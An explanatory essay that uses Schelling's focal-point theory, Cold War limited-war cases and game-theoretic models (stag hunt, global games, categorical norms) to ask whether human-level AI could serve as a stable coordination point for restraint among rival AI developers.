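# Human-level AI as a Schelling point for mutual restraint

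## What would it mean for a capability limit to be a Schelling point?

A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people pick without conferring because each expects the others to find it obvious. It is named after Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Some people who worry about advanced AI have applied the idea to limits on AI capability. The companies and governments that build ever stronger AI might all prefer to stop somewhere, but each will want to stop only if the others do, and they all have to stop at the same level. One option they might choose is to build AI up to the level of human ability and no further.

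By late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were discussing restraint in public. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The limits in OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, concern how capable AI becomes relative to people. But the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it and what would happen to a company that broke it, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,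 2026) notes.

### Meeting in New York

In Schelling's best-known puzzle, two people have to meet in New York City, but they haven't been told where, have no prior agreement, and can't communicate. Each knows only that the other is in the same position. Schelling (1980) tried this on what he called an unscientific sample in New Haven, Connecticut, and reported the results in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon when asked to guess the time as well. In a simpler puzzle, where partners won a prize if they named the same side of a coin, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails.

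Answers like noon are correct only because enough people think they are. Schelling called this tacit coordination, in which people reach matching choices without an explicit or enforceable agreement. He stressed how odd the reasoning is. A man who has lost his wife in a department store can't just predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They need some feature of the situation that each can be sure the other has also picked out.

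Prominence helps people coordinate, and so does uniqueness. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a place to meet a partner. The eleven who chose the house all met, but the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

What counts as obvious also depends on who is choosing. Schelling explained in an interview with Steelman (2005), *Thomas Schelling*, that many of his first respondents were Yale students in the 1950s. At that time, couples from New England's men's and women's colleges met in New York, and every train they took ended at Grand Central. Later students almost never chose Grand Central. A limit on AI would have to be obvious to both engineers and ministers, in more than one country, when it mattered.

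Companies and governments can talk to each other, unlike the two people in New York, but Schelling's account still covers them. He counted bargaining as tacit when the parties can talk but neither would trust the other to keep an agreement, and he thought that even open negotiations need something to draw both sides towards one expected outcome.

The couple in the department store need common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from shared knowledge with the example of a class whose teacher will be late. Every student may know this and still think she is the only one who does. Once somebody says it aloud, each student knows that all the others know, and can act on that.

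### Two rivals who restrain or race

In a simple model, two AI laboratories each choose either to restrain, keeping to some limit on capability, or to race, building past it. The table shows illustrative payoffs for each combination of choices, with the first laboratory's payoff listed first.

| | Second lab restrains | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First lab races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

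Both laboratories do best if both restrain. Racing alone brings an advantage over the rival but also the dangers of the stronger system, so it is worth 3. Restraining while the other races is the worst outcome. The game has two equilibria, both restraining and both racing, because in each case neither laboratory can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

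Whether restraint is wise depends on how likely the rival is to restrain. Call that probability *p*. Restraint then has an expected value of 4*p*, and racing has one of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good when

4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≥ 2/3.

The threshold is 2/3 because a laboratory that restrains itself gains 1 if its rival does the same (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 if its rival races (0 instead of 2). The rival must therefore be at least twice as likely to restrain itself as to race. A laboratory with no idea what its rival will do treats the two as equally likely, so it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. It races, although both laboratories would prefer that neither raced.

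The rival faces the same calculation and will restrain itself only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the first laboratory will too. The first laboratory therefore has to estimate how confident the rival is, and how confident the rival thinks the first laboratory is. This is the New York problem again, but with a heavy penalty for a wrong guess. An obvious stopping place could help by giving both laboratories a shared expectation of where to stop.

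A Schelling point helps only if the payoffs have the right order. Suppose that racing alone were worth 5, mutual restraint 4, mutual racing 2, and restraint alone 0. Each laboratory would then do better by racing whatever the other did, and both would end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an obvious limit doesn't solve it, because both sides can know exactly where the limit is and still do better by crossing it. The usual solution is to repeat the game. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, repetition lets a player reward or punish what the other did before. If each laboratory restrains itself until the other races, and races ever after, a laboratory that breaches the limit gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. It does at least as well by keeping to the limit if each round counts for at least a third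 as much as the one before. This assumes that each side can tell when the other has raced, and that there is a next round, which there would not be if a breach brought lasting dominance.

Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that it is a trust dilemma. States would race to superintelligence because they expect it to bring a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of or to provoke a war over. Even so, a state's choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do, as the paper's own example shows. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so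 it builds. If it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the trust dilemma by a different argument in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 4. They lower the value of racing alone to 3, since a small lead may bring no decisive advantage when rivals can steal or sabotage the leader's models. They raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, since cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. With mutual racing at 1 and lone restraint at 0, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to restrain. These values are judgments, and someone who thinks that even a short lead would be decisive may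 value racing alone at more than 5, which restores the prisoner's dilemma.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a focal point could lead firms to restraint depends on the risk of disaster. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while a safety threshold (the state of safety research, say) rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and that risk does not fall as the firm moves further above it. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint at the threshold is not. If the risk is high, all-out racing is not an equilibrium, but pacing is, with firms that are level at the threshold advancing no faster than safety does. In between, both are equilibria and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the firms will reach, so a focal point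 could make the difference. However, the model assumes that both firms always know where the threshold is, while real laboratories would have to find it.

### The two jobs of a limit

A limit has to pick out a single stopping place among many. The table doesn't show this because it has only one line to keep or cross. Both laboratories could sincerely want to stop, but one might have in mind the ability of an ordinary professional and the other that of the best experts alive. The first would stop, see its rival carry on, wrongly conclude that the rival was racing, and start again.

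The two may also want different limits. For example, the leader might prefer a high limit and the laggard a low one. Schelling also tested games with this kind of conflict. In one, two players win only if they name the same side of a coin, but heads pays one player $3 and the other $2, and tails pays the reverse. Across these games, he found that the player who gains less from the obvious choice quite often makes it anyway, knowing that the other expects it. A focal limit need not be the fairest or safest one, which helps when rivals need to agree but is a problem if the obvious limit is dangerous.

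A limit must also make a breach recognisable, so that each side can make its restraint depend on the other's. A bright line is a limit whose crossing every party can recognise and knows the others can recognise. Katzke and Futerman note that checking compliance does not change the payoffs of a trust dilemma. It works because a laboratory that raced would be seen to race, its rival would follow, and both would be worse off than before. Early warning can also improve the worst outcome, which is to restrain alone. If a laboratory in that position notices in time to resume, and so gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the confidence it needs in its rival falls from 2/3 to 1/2. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for some time after building them, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival could respond.

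A limit can do one of these jobs without the other. No two drivers would independently settle on 47 kilometres an hour as the proper speed for a village street, but once the number is on a sign, a radar gun can catch anyone who exceeds it. By contrast, people converge on Grand Central at noon unprompted, and nobody has to check that they do, since neither gains by going elsewhere. Rivals in AI need a limit that does both. Schelling thought that limits in war do both when they differ in kind from what lies beyond them, as "none" differs from "some", while a limit that is one point on a continuous scale tends to loosen.

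### Why human level, and why not

Human level, for now, means performance equal to people's. Everyone already has this concept. Even an official who has never heard of a training run knows roughly what it would mean for a machine to be as capable as a person, but has no comparable idea of a machine at some other point on the scale. Passing human level would also matter to people because they would no longer be the most capable beings around, which gives the line a meaning that an arbitrary test score lacks. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, a forum post critical of the idea, reports two practical arguments from its supporters, that AI is not catastrophically dangerous until it passes human level and that AI at that level would help with safety research. If both are true, human level is a good place to stop as well as an obvious one.

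The argument against a limit at human level is that developers would be tempted to go past it. A laboratory that has built a system as capable as its own staff has a very valuable product and a strong commercial reason to build the next one. The same forum post argues that a system able to speed up safety research could speed up capability research at least as well, and that breaches would be harder to catch if one person in a garage could do the work of a team of specialists. It also allows that job losses might turn the public against AI strongly enough to make a pause easier. The temptation to continue pushes the game towards the prisoner's dilemma, and it would count against any limit that left AI so valuable. The vagueness of "human level" is a problem for this limit in particular. AI systems can be far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another, and the phrase does not settle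 which tasks matter or which people are the standard, so developers who all meant to stop at human level could stop at different points. Schelling noticed that a house is a good meeting place on a map with only one house. If the map has three equally prominent houses, two people who both decide to meet at a house have a one in three chance of finding each other.

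## Why did Schelling think that limits between rivals must differ in kind?

Schelling developed his view of limits by thinking about war. In the 1950s American and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that a local war would grow into a nuclear one, and both would have wanted to keep it small. In *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), Schelling asked what limits such enemies could settle on. The article became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, and he added an appendix on nuclear weapons to the book. He returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length.

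### Why "no gas" is easier to settle on than "some gas"

Enemies find it hard to negotiate limits. Once the fighting starts they may have no reliable way to talk, and before it starts a government that offers to discuss limits may look too eager to avoid a war. Schelling noticed that a government may also stay silent because it wants its enemy to think that any war would be unlimited, a fear that could stop the enemy from starting one. So each side mostly proposes limits through what it does and doesn't do, and the other side has to work out the rule from the pattern.

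Schelling's standard example was poison gas, which the European powers did not use against each other's forces in the Second World War. They had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, but he didn't think the treaty explained their restraint. It gave them a rule they could choose to keep, and each kept it on condition that the others did. He was more interested in the content of the rule. Governments could have allowed gas against soldiers only, or in defence only, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have favoured neither side. But a general who sees that the enemy has fired gas shells at a trench can't tell whether the enemy is following one of those rules or none, and he has to decide at once how to reply. He has much less to interpret if the enemy has fired no gas shells at all.

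Governments may have refrained from using gas because they gave up little by doing so. A commenter on the Isegoria post argues that gas shells were of little use except in the right weather, since their main effect was to make the enemy work in masks, and that most commanders would have preferred more high explosive. If so, the example would still show which rule was easiest to find, but it would be weaker evidence that rivals can keep to a limit when crossing it would benefit them greatly, as it probably would with AI.

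Schelling thought that open negotiations also need an obvious stopping place, because most bargains have a range of outcomes that both sides would accept if they had to, and each side knows this about the other. Anywhere in that range, either side can hope that the other will give a little more. To stand firm, a negotiator needs an answer to the question "If not here, where?" If he has been demanding 60% and comes down to 50%, he can plausibly refuse to go lower, but if he comes down to 49%, the other side will expect 48% next.

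On a battlefield, the limit might be a river. A retreating army can make a stand there, and its enemy will expect it to. If the army gives up the river and halts in the fields behind it, nobody has a reason to think it will stay. Schelling tested this with a map on which two commanders had to choose the same line without conferring, or else fight. Of the 22 people who played one of the commanders, 14 drew their line along the river. Across both sides, the 15 players who avoided the river drew 14 different lines. The map also had roads, but too many for any one to stand out.

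A government thinking of crossing a limit faces the same question. If it can't show where it will stop next, its enemy may assume that it won't stop. Schelling argued that Western troops who crossed the Soviet border would have had no obvious place to halt, so the Soviet government could not have ignored even a small incursion without conceding that all its territory was open to attack. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, he gave a similar reason why the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 stayed in the Caribbean. The Soviet Union could have answered the American blockade of Cuba by putting pressure on Turkey, where the United States had missiles of its own, but Soviet leaders could not be confident that a dispute that spread to Turkey would stop there.

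### The limits of the Korean War

In the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, American-led forces fought North Korea and then China. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, or use nuclear weapons. Its enemies left American bases in Japan alone, attacked American ships only with shore guns, and bombed nothing in South Korea, not even the vital port area of Pusan. Each side therefore had a sanctuary that the other could have attacked. Schelling wrote that the fighting within these limits was as dense as in the campaigns of the world wars.

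Most of these limits were differences in kind. The Yalu was distinctive as both a river and a national border. A rule that allowed a few raids into China would have had to specify how many, and neither side had reason to expect the other to think of the same number. Schelling made the same point about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*. If ten were acceptable, there was no clear reason to rule out eleven. If an air force could use one on the Yalu bridges, it would soon find a second target almost as important, and then a third.

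He found the same pattern in Indochina, where the United States had sent the French army equipment but no troops. He thought that Washington could have added air support and everyone would have understood that it was still withholding ground forces, but that if it had sent some ground troops, it could not have persuaded anyone that the number would not grow. A rival can therefore have several limits to fall back on, provided that each differs in kind from the next.

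In the Korean ground war, the strongest candidate for a stopping place was the 38th parallel, which had divided North from South. The main alternative was the "waist", where the peninsula narrows. It offered a shorter line to defend, and an army could advance or retreat to it without seeming committed to going further. The parallel had no such physical advantage, but everyone knew it as a line on the map. It was a weak barrier, since armies crossed it in both directions in 1950 before the front settled near it.

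### Why a small nuclear weapon still counts as nuclear

By the time Schelling wrote his appendix, the United States was developing nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use in a local battle. Some people argued that these were just another kind of artillery, and that firing a small nuclear shell would not cross any limit if it did the same damage as a heavy conventional bombardment.

Schelling agreed that the characteristics of nuclear weapons no longer gave much reason to treat them as special. But he thought the argument for treating them like other weapons ignored how limits work. People regarded nuclear weapons as different and knew that their enemies did too, so a government that used one had to expect a response to the fact that it had gone nuclear, regardless of the damage. Schelling compared this to crossing the Soviet border with Iran. The land a hundred miles north of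 the border was much like the land a hundred miles south, but an army that crossed it would change the war. Bows and arrows also kill people, but nobody expects an enemy to refrain from using them. Schelling called the limit on nuclear weapons a tradition, and held that its authority came from these expectations.

Small nuclear weapons strengthened Schelling's case. As the range of sizes and uses filled in, a government that wanted to permit some nuclear weapons had no good reason to draw its line at any particular place above zero, so the line at zero stood out more.

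Because the distinction depends on expectations, governments can strengthen or weaken it. Schelling thought that even talks about a ban on nuclear tests would strengthen it, and that using nuclear explosives to move earth on building projects would weaken it. The first use of a nuclear weapon in a limited war might destroy the tradition for good. President Eisenhower used to say that nuclear weapons should be treated like artillery, but in a later book Schelling cited the president's willingness to negotiate a halt to testing as evidence that Eisenhower felt the distinction too.

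Such conventions can also be easy to evade. In an interview held by the broadcaster WGBH, a participant in Cold War crisis games recalled that play rarely came close to nuclear use. Besides the tradition about nuclear weapons, he remembered a strong belief that American and Soviet troops must never shoot at each other. The team playing the Soviets was more willing to send East German troops against the Americans, which technically kept to the convention but still started a fight.

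It is less clear how much the nuclear tradition mattered in Korea. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Schelling said he did not recall the American government or public worrying much that using nuclear weapons there would show that they were usable, or would prevent a tradition of non-use from forming. He thought the United States might have had more than enough other reasons to hold back. Korea is therefore better evidence of how a precedent begins than of how one restrains people. By 1964 President Johnson could point to nineteen years without any country using a nuclear weapon against another, and Schelling thought that record was part of the reason restraint continued.

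If Schelling was right, a line can be physically arbitrary and still be firm as a convention. A limit at human level could therefore hold even if nothing special happens inside an AI system when it overtakes people, as long as rivals treat that point as special and expect each other to do so. But the nuclear convention had two large advantages: a nuclear explosion is very hard to mistake for anything else, and the tradition had years to form. AI developers have no comparable record of stopping anywhere.

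### What numbers can do

Schelling concluded in 1957 that the terms of a tacit agreement can't be just a matter of degree. Yet many of his examples of focal points are numbers. He wrote that a car salesman who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63 is practically begging the customer to knock off the $7.63. The governments sharing the costs of UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency set up during the Second World War, considered many formulas and settled on 1% of each country's gross national product. Several oil-producing countries in the Middle East arrived at a 50–50 split of royalties within a few years of each other.

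These numbers work because each one stands out from its neighbours. Fifty per cent is the only equal split between two parties, and 1% is about the simplest percentage. The status quo can also stand out, since nobody has to propose it, and so can the first number that anyone mentions. In one of Schelling's games, a player had time to propose a letter before the organiser cut off communication, and 13 of the 17 people who then had to choose a letter picked that one, although it might have suited the other player badly. A laboratory that was first to name a specific limit on AI might have a similar influence, but Altman and Brockman's proposal did not name one.

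One weakness of round numbers is that there are many of them. Schelling asked 41 people to name a sum of money, which they would receive if they all named the same one. All but three chose a power of ten, but the most popular answer, $1 million, got only 12 votes. Extra information can also make a number less obvious. When he asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a $25 tax without conferring, most divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. But when he also told them about family size and spending habits, most split the tax equally, because the details had made income seem less obviously the right basis.

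Most of the real cases also involve people who could negotiate openly and were dividing money. Once governments had agreed to pay 1%, they could check the accounts to see who had paid. These cases are weaker evidence that a number can work as a limit when rivals must find it without talking and are then constantly tempted to exceed it.

### Five tests for a limit

Schelling did not set out a checklist, but his examples suggest five questions to ask about any proposed limit.

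1. Is it simple? Both sides should be able to state it in a few words, without exceptions. "No gas" passes, while "no gas except in defence and after a warning" does not.
2. Is it discrete? An action should either cross the limit or not. Sending equipment but no soldiers passes, and sending only a modest number of soldiers fails.
3. Can both sides see it? A limit that passes this test is a bright line. The strait between Taiwan and mainland China passes, because nobody could mistake an attack across it for a small adjustment of the front.
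4. Does it have precedent? A limit is easier to expect if people have kept to it before. Nuclear weapons passed this test more easily with every year in which no one used them.
5. Is there no equally good line just beyond it? If there is, a rival can cross the first and promise to stop at the second. Taiwan's coast passes because a force that had taken part of the island would have no natural place to stop.

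A limit can pass some of these tests and fail others. The 38th parallel was simple and had a precedent, but it had a nearby alternative in Korea's narrow waist, a little farther north. Discreteness helps rivals both find the same limit and keep to it. Simplicity and precedent mostly help them find it, while visibility and the lack of a nearby alternative mostly help them keep to it.

### Are these limits stable, or only easier to find?

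Schelling was careful not to overstate his evidence. He suggested an exercise in which several people each write down a rule for the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if all the rules match. The rules could restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, the number used, or anything else. He predicted that people who wrote simple rules, such as no use at all, would match others and that almost nobody else would. But he added that the exercise would not prove which limits are stable. He was just as cautious about whether enemies can limit a war without talking. He thought the facts that Korea stayed limited and that gas went unused were more persuasive evidence of this than his theory, which was a guide to where such limits are likely to be.

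He did have a reason to expect some stability, which was that a rival who breaks a limit may not find another. A small calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that crossing a limit brings a gain of *b*. With probability *q* the two sides quickly settle on a new limit, and otherwise they find none and the side that crossed loses *L*. Crossing then pays if

*b* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

Suppose *L* is 10. If there is another obvious line nearby, *q* might be 0.8, and crossing is worthwhile for any gain above 2. Without one, *q* might be 0.1, and the gain must exceed 9. A limit with nothing comparable beyond it is therefore much more likely to hold, but a gain above 10 would justify crossing it even if the rivals were certain never to find another.

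China's entry into the Korean War shows that a country may cross even a clear limit when the stakes are high. Schelling treated nationality as one of the distinctions that keep wars limited, and the difference between no Chinese troops and some is as clear as the difference between no gas and some. China sent its army anyway. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling judged that it did so mainly to keep the United States from conquering all of Korea, and he saw no American breach that had released China from an obligation to stay out. The war still stayed within its other limits.

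The lack of a fallback also makes a breach more dangerous. Schelling observed that if everyone expects a war to run out of control after the first nuclear explosion, they will be reluctant to cause one, but the same expectation could speed up escalation if one occurs. Other strategists wanted more points at which escalation could stop. Bernard Brodie, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, objected to the idea that the line between conventional and nuclear weapons was the only barrier to escalation. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that even a major nuclear war might spare cities. Schelling took the proposal seriously because he thought restraint could make sense in a war of any size.

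But preparing a fallback also makes the first limit less risky to break, because it raises *q* in the calculation above. Rivals who agreed to stop AI at human level would face the same tradeoff. Preparing a second limit could contain the damage if somebody passed the first, but it would also reassure a laboratory that was thinking of doing so.

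## Why does a line on a continuous scale tend to slip?

Schelling argued mostly from examples, but game theorists have since found a more exact reason why a number makes a poor limit. Two rivals who measure the same thing will get slightly different answers, and near the line that difference is enough to make each doubt what the other will do, even if neither wants to cheat.

*Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) explains this with an example about sanctions. Suppose that France and the United States both want to punish any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians, but neither wants to act alone. Each makes its own estimate of the deaths in Syria. If the American estimate is just above 1%, the French one has a roughly even chance of being below 1%, so the Americans can't count on French support and may decide to do nothing. A rule against chemical weapons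 doesn't have this problem, because if American surveyors find traces of gas, French surveyors have probably found them too.

### A number that each side measures for itself

Two AI laboratories could adopt a threshold convention, "restrain while measured capability is below *k*, race once it is above", where capability is that of the most advanced system either of them has. A reading above *k* is therefore evidence that one of them has broken the limit. Each laboratory takes its own reading, with a small, independent error. Before they measure, neither has any reason to think one level more likely than another. With the payoffs in the earlier table (4 each if both restrain, 2 each if both race, 3 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone), a laboratory should restrain only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will.

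Suppose a laboratory's reading is exactly *k*. Its rival's reading is as likely to be lower as higher, so there is a 50% chance that the rival will restrain. This is less than two-thirds, so the laboratory races. A laboratory with a reading slightly below *k* also races, because its confidence that the rival will restrain is only slightly above 50%.

How far below depends on the size of the errors. If errors in either direction are equally likely at every size up to *e*, a laboratory reaches two-thirds confidence only when its reading is about 0.37*e* below *k*, so each will start racing at that lower level. Each can also work out that the other will do this, which makes the lower level the new line. A laboratory just below the new line then has the same doubts as before. On a 100-point scale with the line at 60 and errors of up to 3 points, each round of this reasoning lowers the line by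 about 1.1 points. Ten rounds lower it to about 49, and further rounds lower it more. Better measurement makes the steps smaller, but the line still slips unless the measurement is perfect.

In *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues prove that under these assumptions no threshold is an equilibrium unless the required confidence is exactly 50%. It doesn't help if the two sides use different thresholds, or if they agree to treat every reading as simply "over" or "under". The agreement fails because a laboratory with a reading just under the line still knows that it was close.

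If the required confidence is below 50%, the line slips upwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, for example, require a confidence of only one-third. A laboratory that read slightly more than *k* would still restrain, and so would one that read slightly more than that, until no reading was high enough to make either laboratory race. Both would go on restraining, which is the better outcome, but *k* would not affect their decisions.

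People don't need to be expert reasoners for this to happen. Yoeli and colleagues ran simulations in which every player began with the same threshold, five-sevenths of the way up the scale. More successful strategies spread from round to round, and a few players switched at random. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the players abandoned the threshold and ended up either always acting or never acting.

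Some thresholds can survive under different assumptions, such as a coarser scale. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that on a scale with ten levels, where a reading can be wrong by at most one level, a threshold holds for any required confidence between 1/3 and 2/3. The AI game requires 2/3, which is at the very top of that range. With twenty levels and errors of up to two, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6, which excludes 2/3. A limit defined by a few broad grades could therefore hold if assessors never disagreed by much, but splitting the grades more finely would undermine it.

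The assumption that all levels are equally likely also matters. Suppose both laboratories expect capability to be around 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and their measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5. A laboratory with a high reading then suspects that part of it is error and that its rival's reading is lower. Yoeli and colleagues' formula now allows only one threshold, at about 64, whether human level is at 55 or 80. In the simulations, even this kind of threshold unravelled.

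### An event that each side can detect

Suppose instead that the limit concerns something that either has or hasn't happened, and that each laboratory detects it correctly 95% of the time. Before they look, the chance of a breach is 50%. The two laboratories see the same thing if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. A laboratory that sees no breach is 90.5% sure that its rival saw none either, well above the two-thirds it needs, so it restrains. A laboratory that sees a breach puts the chance that its rival saw none at only 9.5%, so it races. Neither has any reason to depart from this rule.

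The detector can be much less accurate than this, since about 79% is enough with the same payoffs. A threshold on a continuous scale fails even if the readings are accurate to a thousandth of a point. The detector works because nobody can get a reading that is only just a breach. Hoffman and colleagues use the term "categorical norms" for rules that depend on what kind of thing happened. They think this difference explains why so many norms ignore the amounts that people care about.

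An event is less useful as a limit if breaches are rare compared with false alarms. If the chance of a breach is 1% and each laboratory is still right 95% of the time, most alarms are false. A laboratory that thinks it sees a breach will be about 80% sure that its rival saw nothing, so it will keep restraining itself, and a real breach may get no response. At this accuracy, the laboratories will respond to alarms only if they put the chance of a breach above about 2.4%.

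Categorical norms can also be crude. During the Second World War, some of Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or more humane than conventional weapons on Iwo Jima. Many commentators criticised Barack Obama for considering war over the Syrian government's use of gas after doing little while it killed roughly 100,000 civilians by other means. Hoffman and colleagues reply that a norm against gas limits the killing somewhat, and that governments can sustain it when they can't sustain a norm about the number of deaths. Similarly, a yes-or-no limit on AI might allow some dangerous systems and forbid some harmless ones, but still be easier to keep than a numerical limit that tracked the danger more closely.

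Hoffman and colleagues also give the example of human rights. People have these rights because they are human, whatever their intelligence, even though a clever chimpanzee may be smarter than a young child. A norm based on intelligence, they argue, would unravel. "No AI beyond human level" is a rule about ability, although the word "human" makes it sound like a rule about a category. It would work as a categorical norm only if both sides could point to something that happens when a system passes human level.

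Hoffman and colleagues accept that people prefer categories partly because they are easier to notice and remember, but they doubt that this explains cases like Iwo Jima, where the stakes were high and officials thought carefully. Their theory is also more specific, predicting that people should pay more attention to categories when they need others to join in a punishment, and more attention to amounts when acting for themselves.

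Yoeli and colleagues tested this on Americans and Canadians recruited online. In one study, 501 people read several stories, including one about a government that had executed between one and ten protest leaders. A control group read that rumours of executions were unfounded. People judged even one execution much worse than none, but additional executions made no detectable difference. In another story, support for defending an invaded island rose with its population, but each extra thousand inhabitants had only about a twenty-fifth of the effect of the invasion itself. However, each person saw only one version of each story, and the lack of another number for comparison could by itself make people ignore the number they saw.

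A second study, with 578 people and small sums of money, comes closer to testing the theory. Participants learned that another player had chosen an unfair die, which put someone's bonus at risk. As the theory predicts, the size of the possible loss affected how much they would pay to avoid such a player more than how much they would pay to punish one. But participants punished alone, so the study did not test whether people who must act together rely on categories.

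### When the gain from racing grows with capability

So far racing alone has been worth the same at every level of capability. More plausibly, a laboratory gains more from racing alone when the systems it can build are more capable. Let *θ* be the capability reached, and let racing alone be worth 1 + *θ*, with the other payoffs unchanged. Suppose that human level is at *θ* = 2, where racing alone is worth 3 as before. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is at least as good as racing when

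4*p* ≥ (1 + *θ*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≥ 2/(5 − *θ*).

| Capability *θ* | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 (human level) | 3 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 4 | 100% |

When *θ* is above 3, each laboratory does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If both laboratories knew *θ* exactly, they could keep to a line set at any value up to 3, and they might well pick human level because it was the obvious choice.

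Small private errors take this choice away. A laboratory with a reading above 3 will race. A laboratory with a reading just below 3 will also race, because it needs to be almost certain that its rival will restrain, and there is nearly an even chance that the rival's reading is above 3. If errors can be as large as 0.1, this first step lowers the line from 3 to about 2.87. The rival can work this out, so a second step lowers the line to about 2.76 and a third to about 2.67. The line keeps falling past human level, because a laboratory there needs 67% confidence that its rival will restrain and has only about 50%. It stops close to *θ* = 1, where 50% is enough. Both laboratories may find human level the obvious place to stop, and both may prefer stopping there to an all-out race, but neither can safely restrain above 1.

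Games of this kind are called global games. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows that when two players have two choices each, this step-by-step reasoning forces both to the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero. In a symmetric game, that is the choice a player would make if the other were equally likely to pick either option.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) recounts an example in which two people decide whether to invest. Each gets *θ* if both invest, a lone investor gets *θ* − 1, and anyone who stays out gets nothing. When both know *θ* and it lies between 0 and 1, they might both invest or both stay out. When each sees *θ* with a small private error, each invests if their reading is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below. Morris and Shin point out that the players can arrive at this rule without following the whole chain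 of reasoning. Each can treat the other's decision as a coin toss and choose the better option.

In the investment example, a person should stay out when *θ* is below 0, whatever the other person does. But the AI game has no level of capability at which a laboratory should restrain whatever its rival does, because restraining alone is worth 0 and racing alongside the rival is worth 2. Both laboratories might therefore race at every level. If they restrain at all, a line below 1 won't hold either. At *θ* = 0.5, a laboratory needs only 44% confidence that its rival will restrain and has about 50%, so it will keep restraining a little above the line, and the line will slip up to 1. The payoffs leave only one level at which the laboratories could switch from restraint to racing, whichever level they find obvious.

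Changing the payoffs moves that level. With the early warning described above, which makes restraining alone worth 1 instead of 0, the confidence needed is 1/(4 − *θ*), or 50% at *θ* = 2. This would move the stopping place to human level, but only because this example puts human level at 2. If human level were at 2.5, the laboratories would still start racing at 2.

Like the unravelling of a threshold convention, this result requires small, independent private errors and a roughly uniform prior, meaning that the laboratories think all levels about equally likely before they measure. It also assumes that both are equally well informed. A real laboratory knows far more about its own systems than about its rival's, so the chance that its rival will restrain need not be 50%. Finally, the reasoning starts from a level at which racing is better whatever the rival does. Someone who thinks superintelligence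 would be so dangerous that a laboratory could never gain by racing while its rival restrains will reject that starting point, and then both laboratories could restrain at every level.

### Salami tactics and red lines

A rival who wants to pass a limit on a continuous scale can use salami tactics, moving in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that a child must have invented them. In his example, a boy whose parents tell him not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades about, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

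A laboratory facing this might find no single step worth a response. Suppose it loses 1 unit for every point by which its rival passes the limit, and would lose 5 units by going back to racing. It would respond to a jump of 20 points, but not to a step of one point, because it would lose more by responding than it loses from the step. It may suspect that more steps are coming, but after each one it can also hope that the rival has finished.

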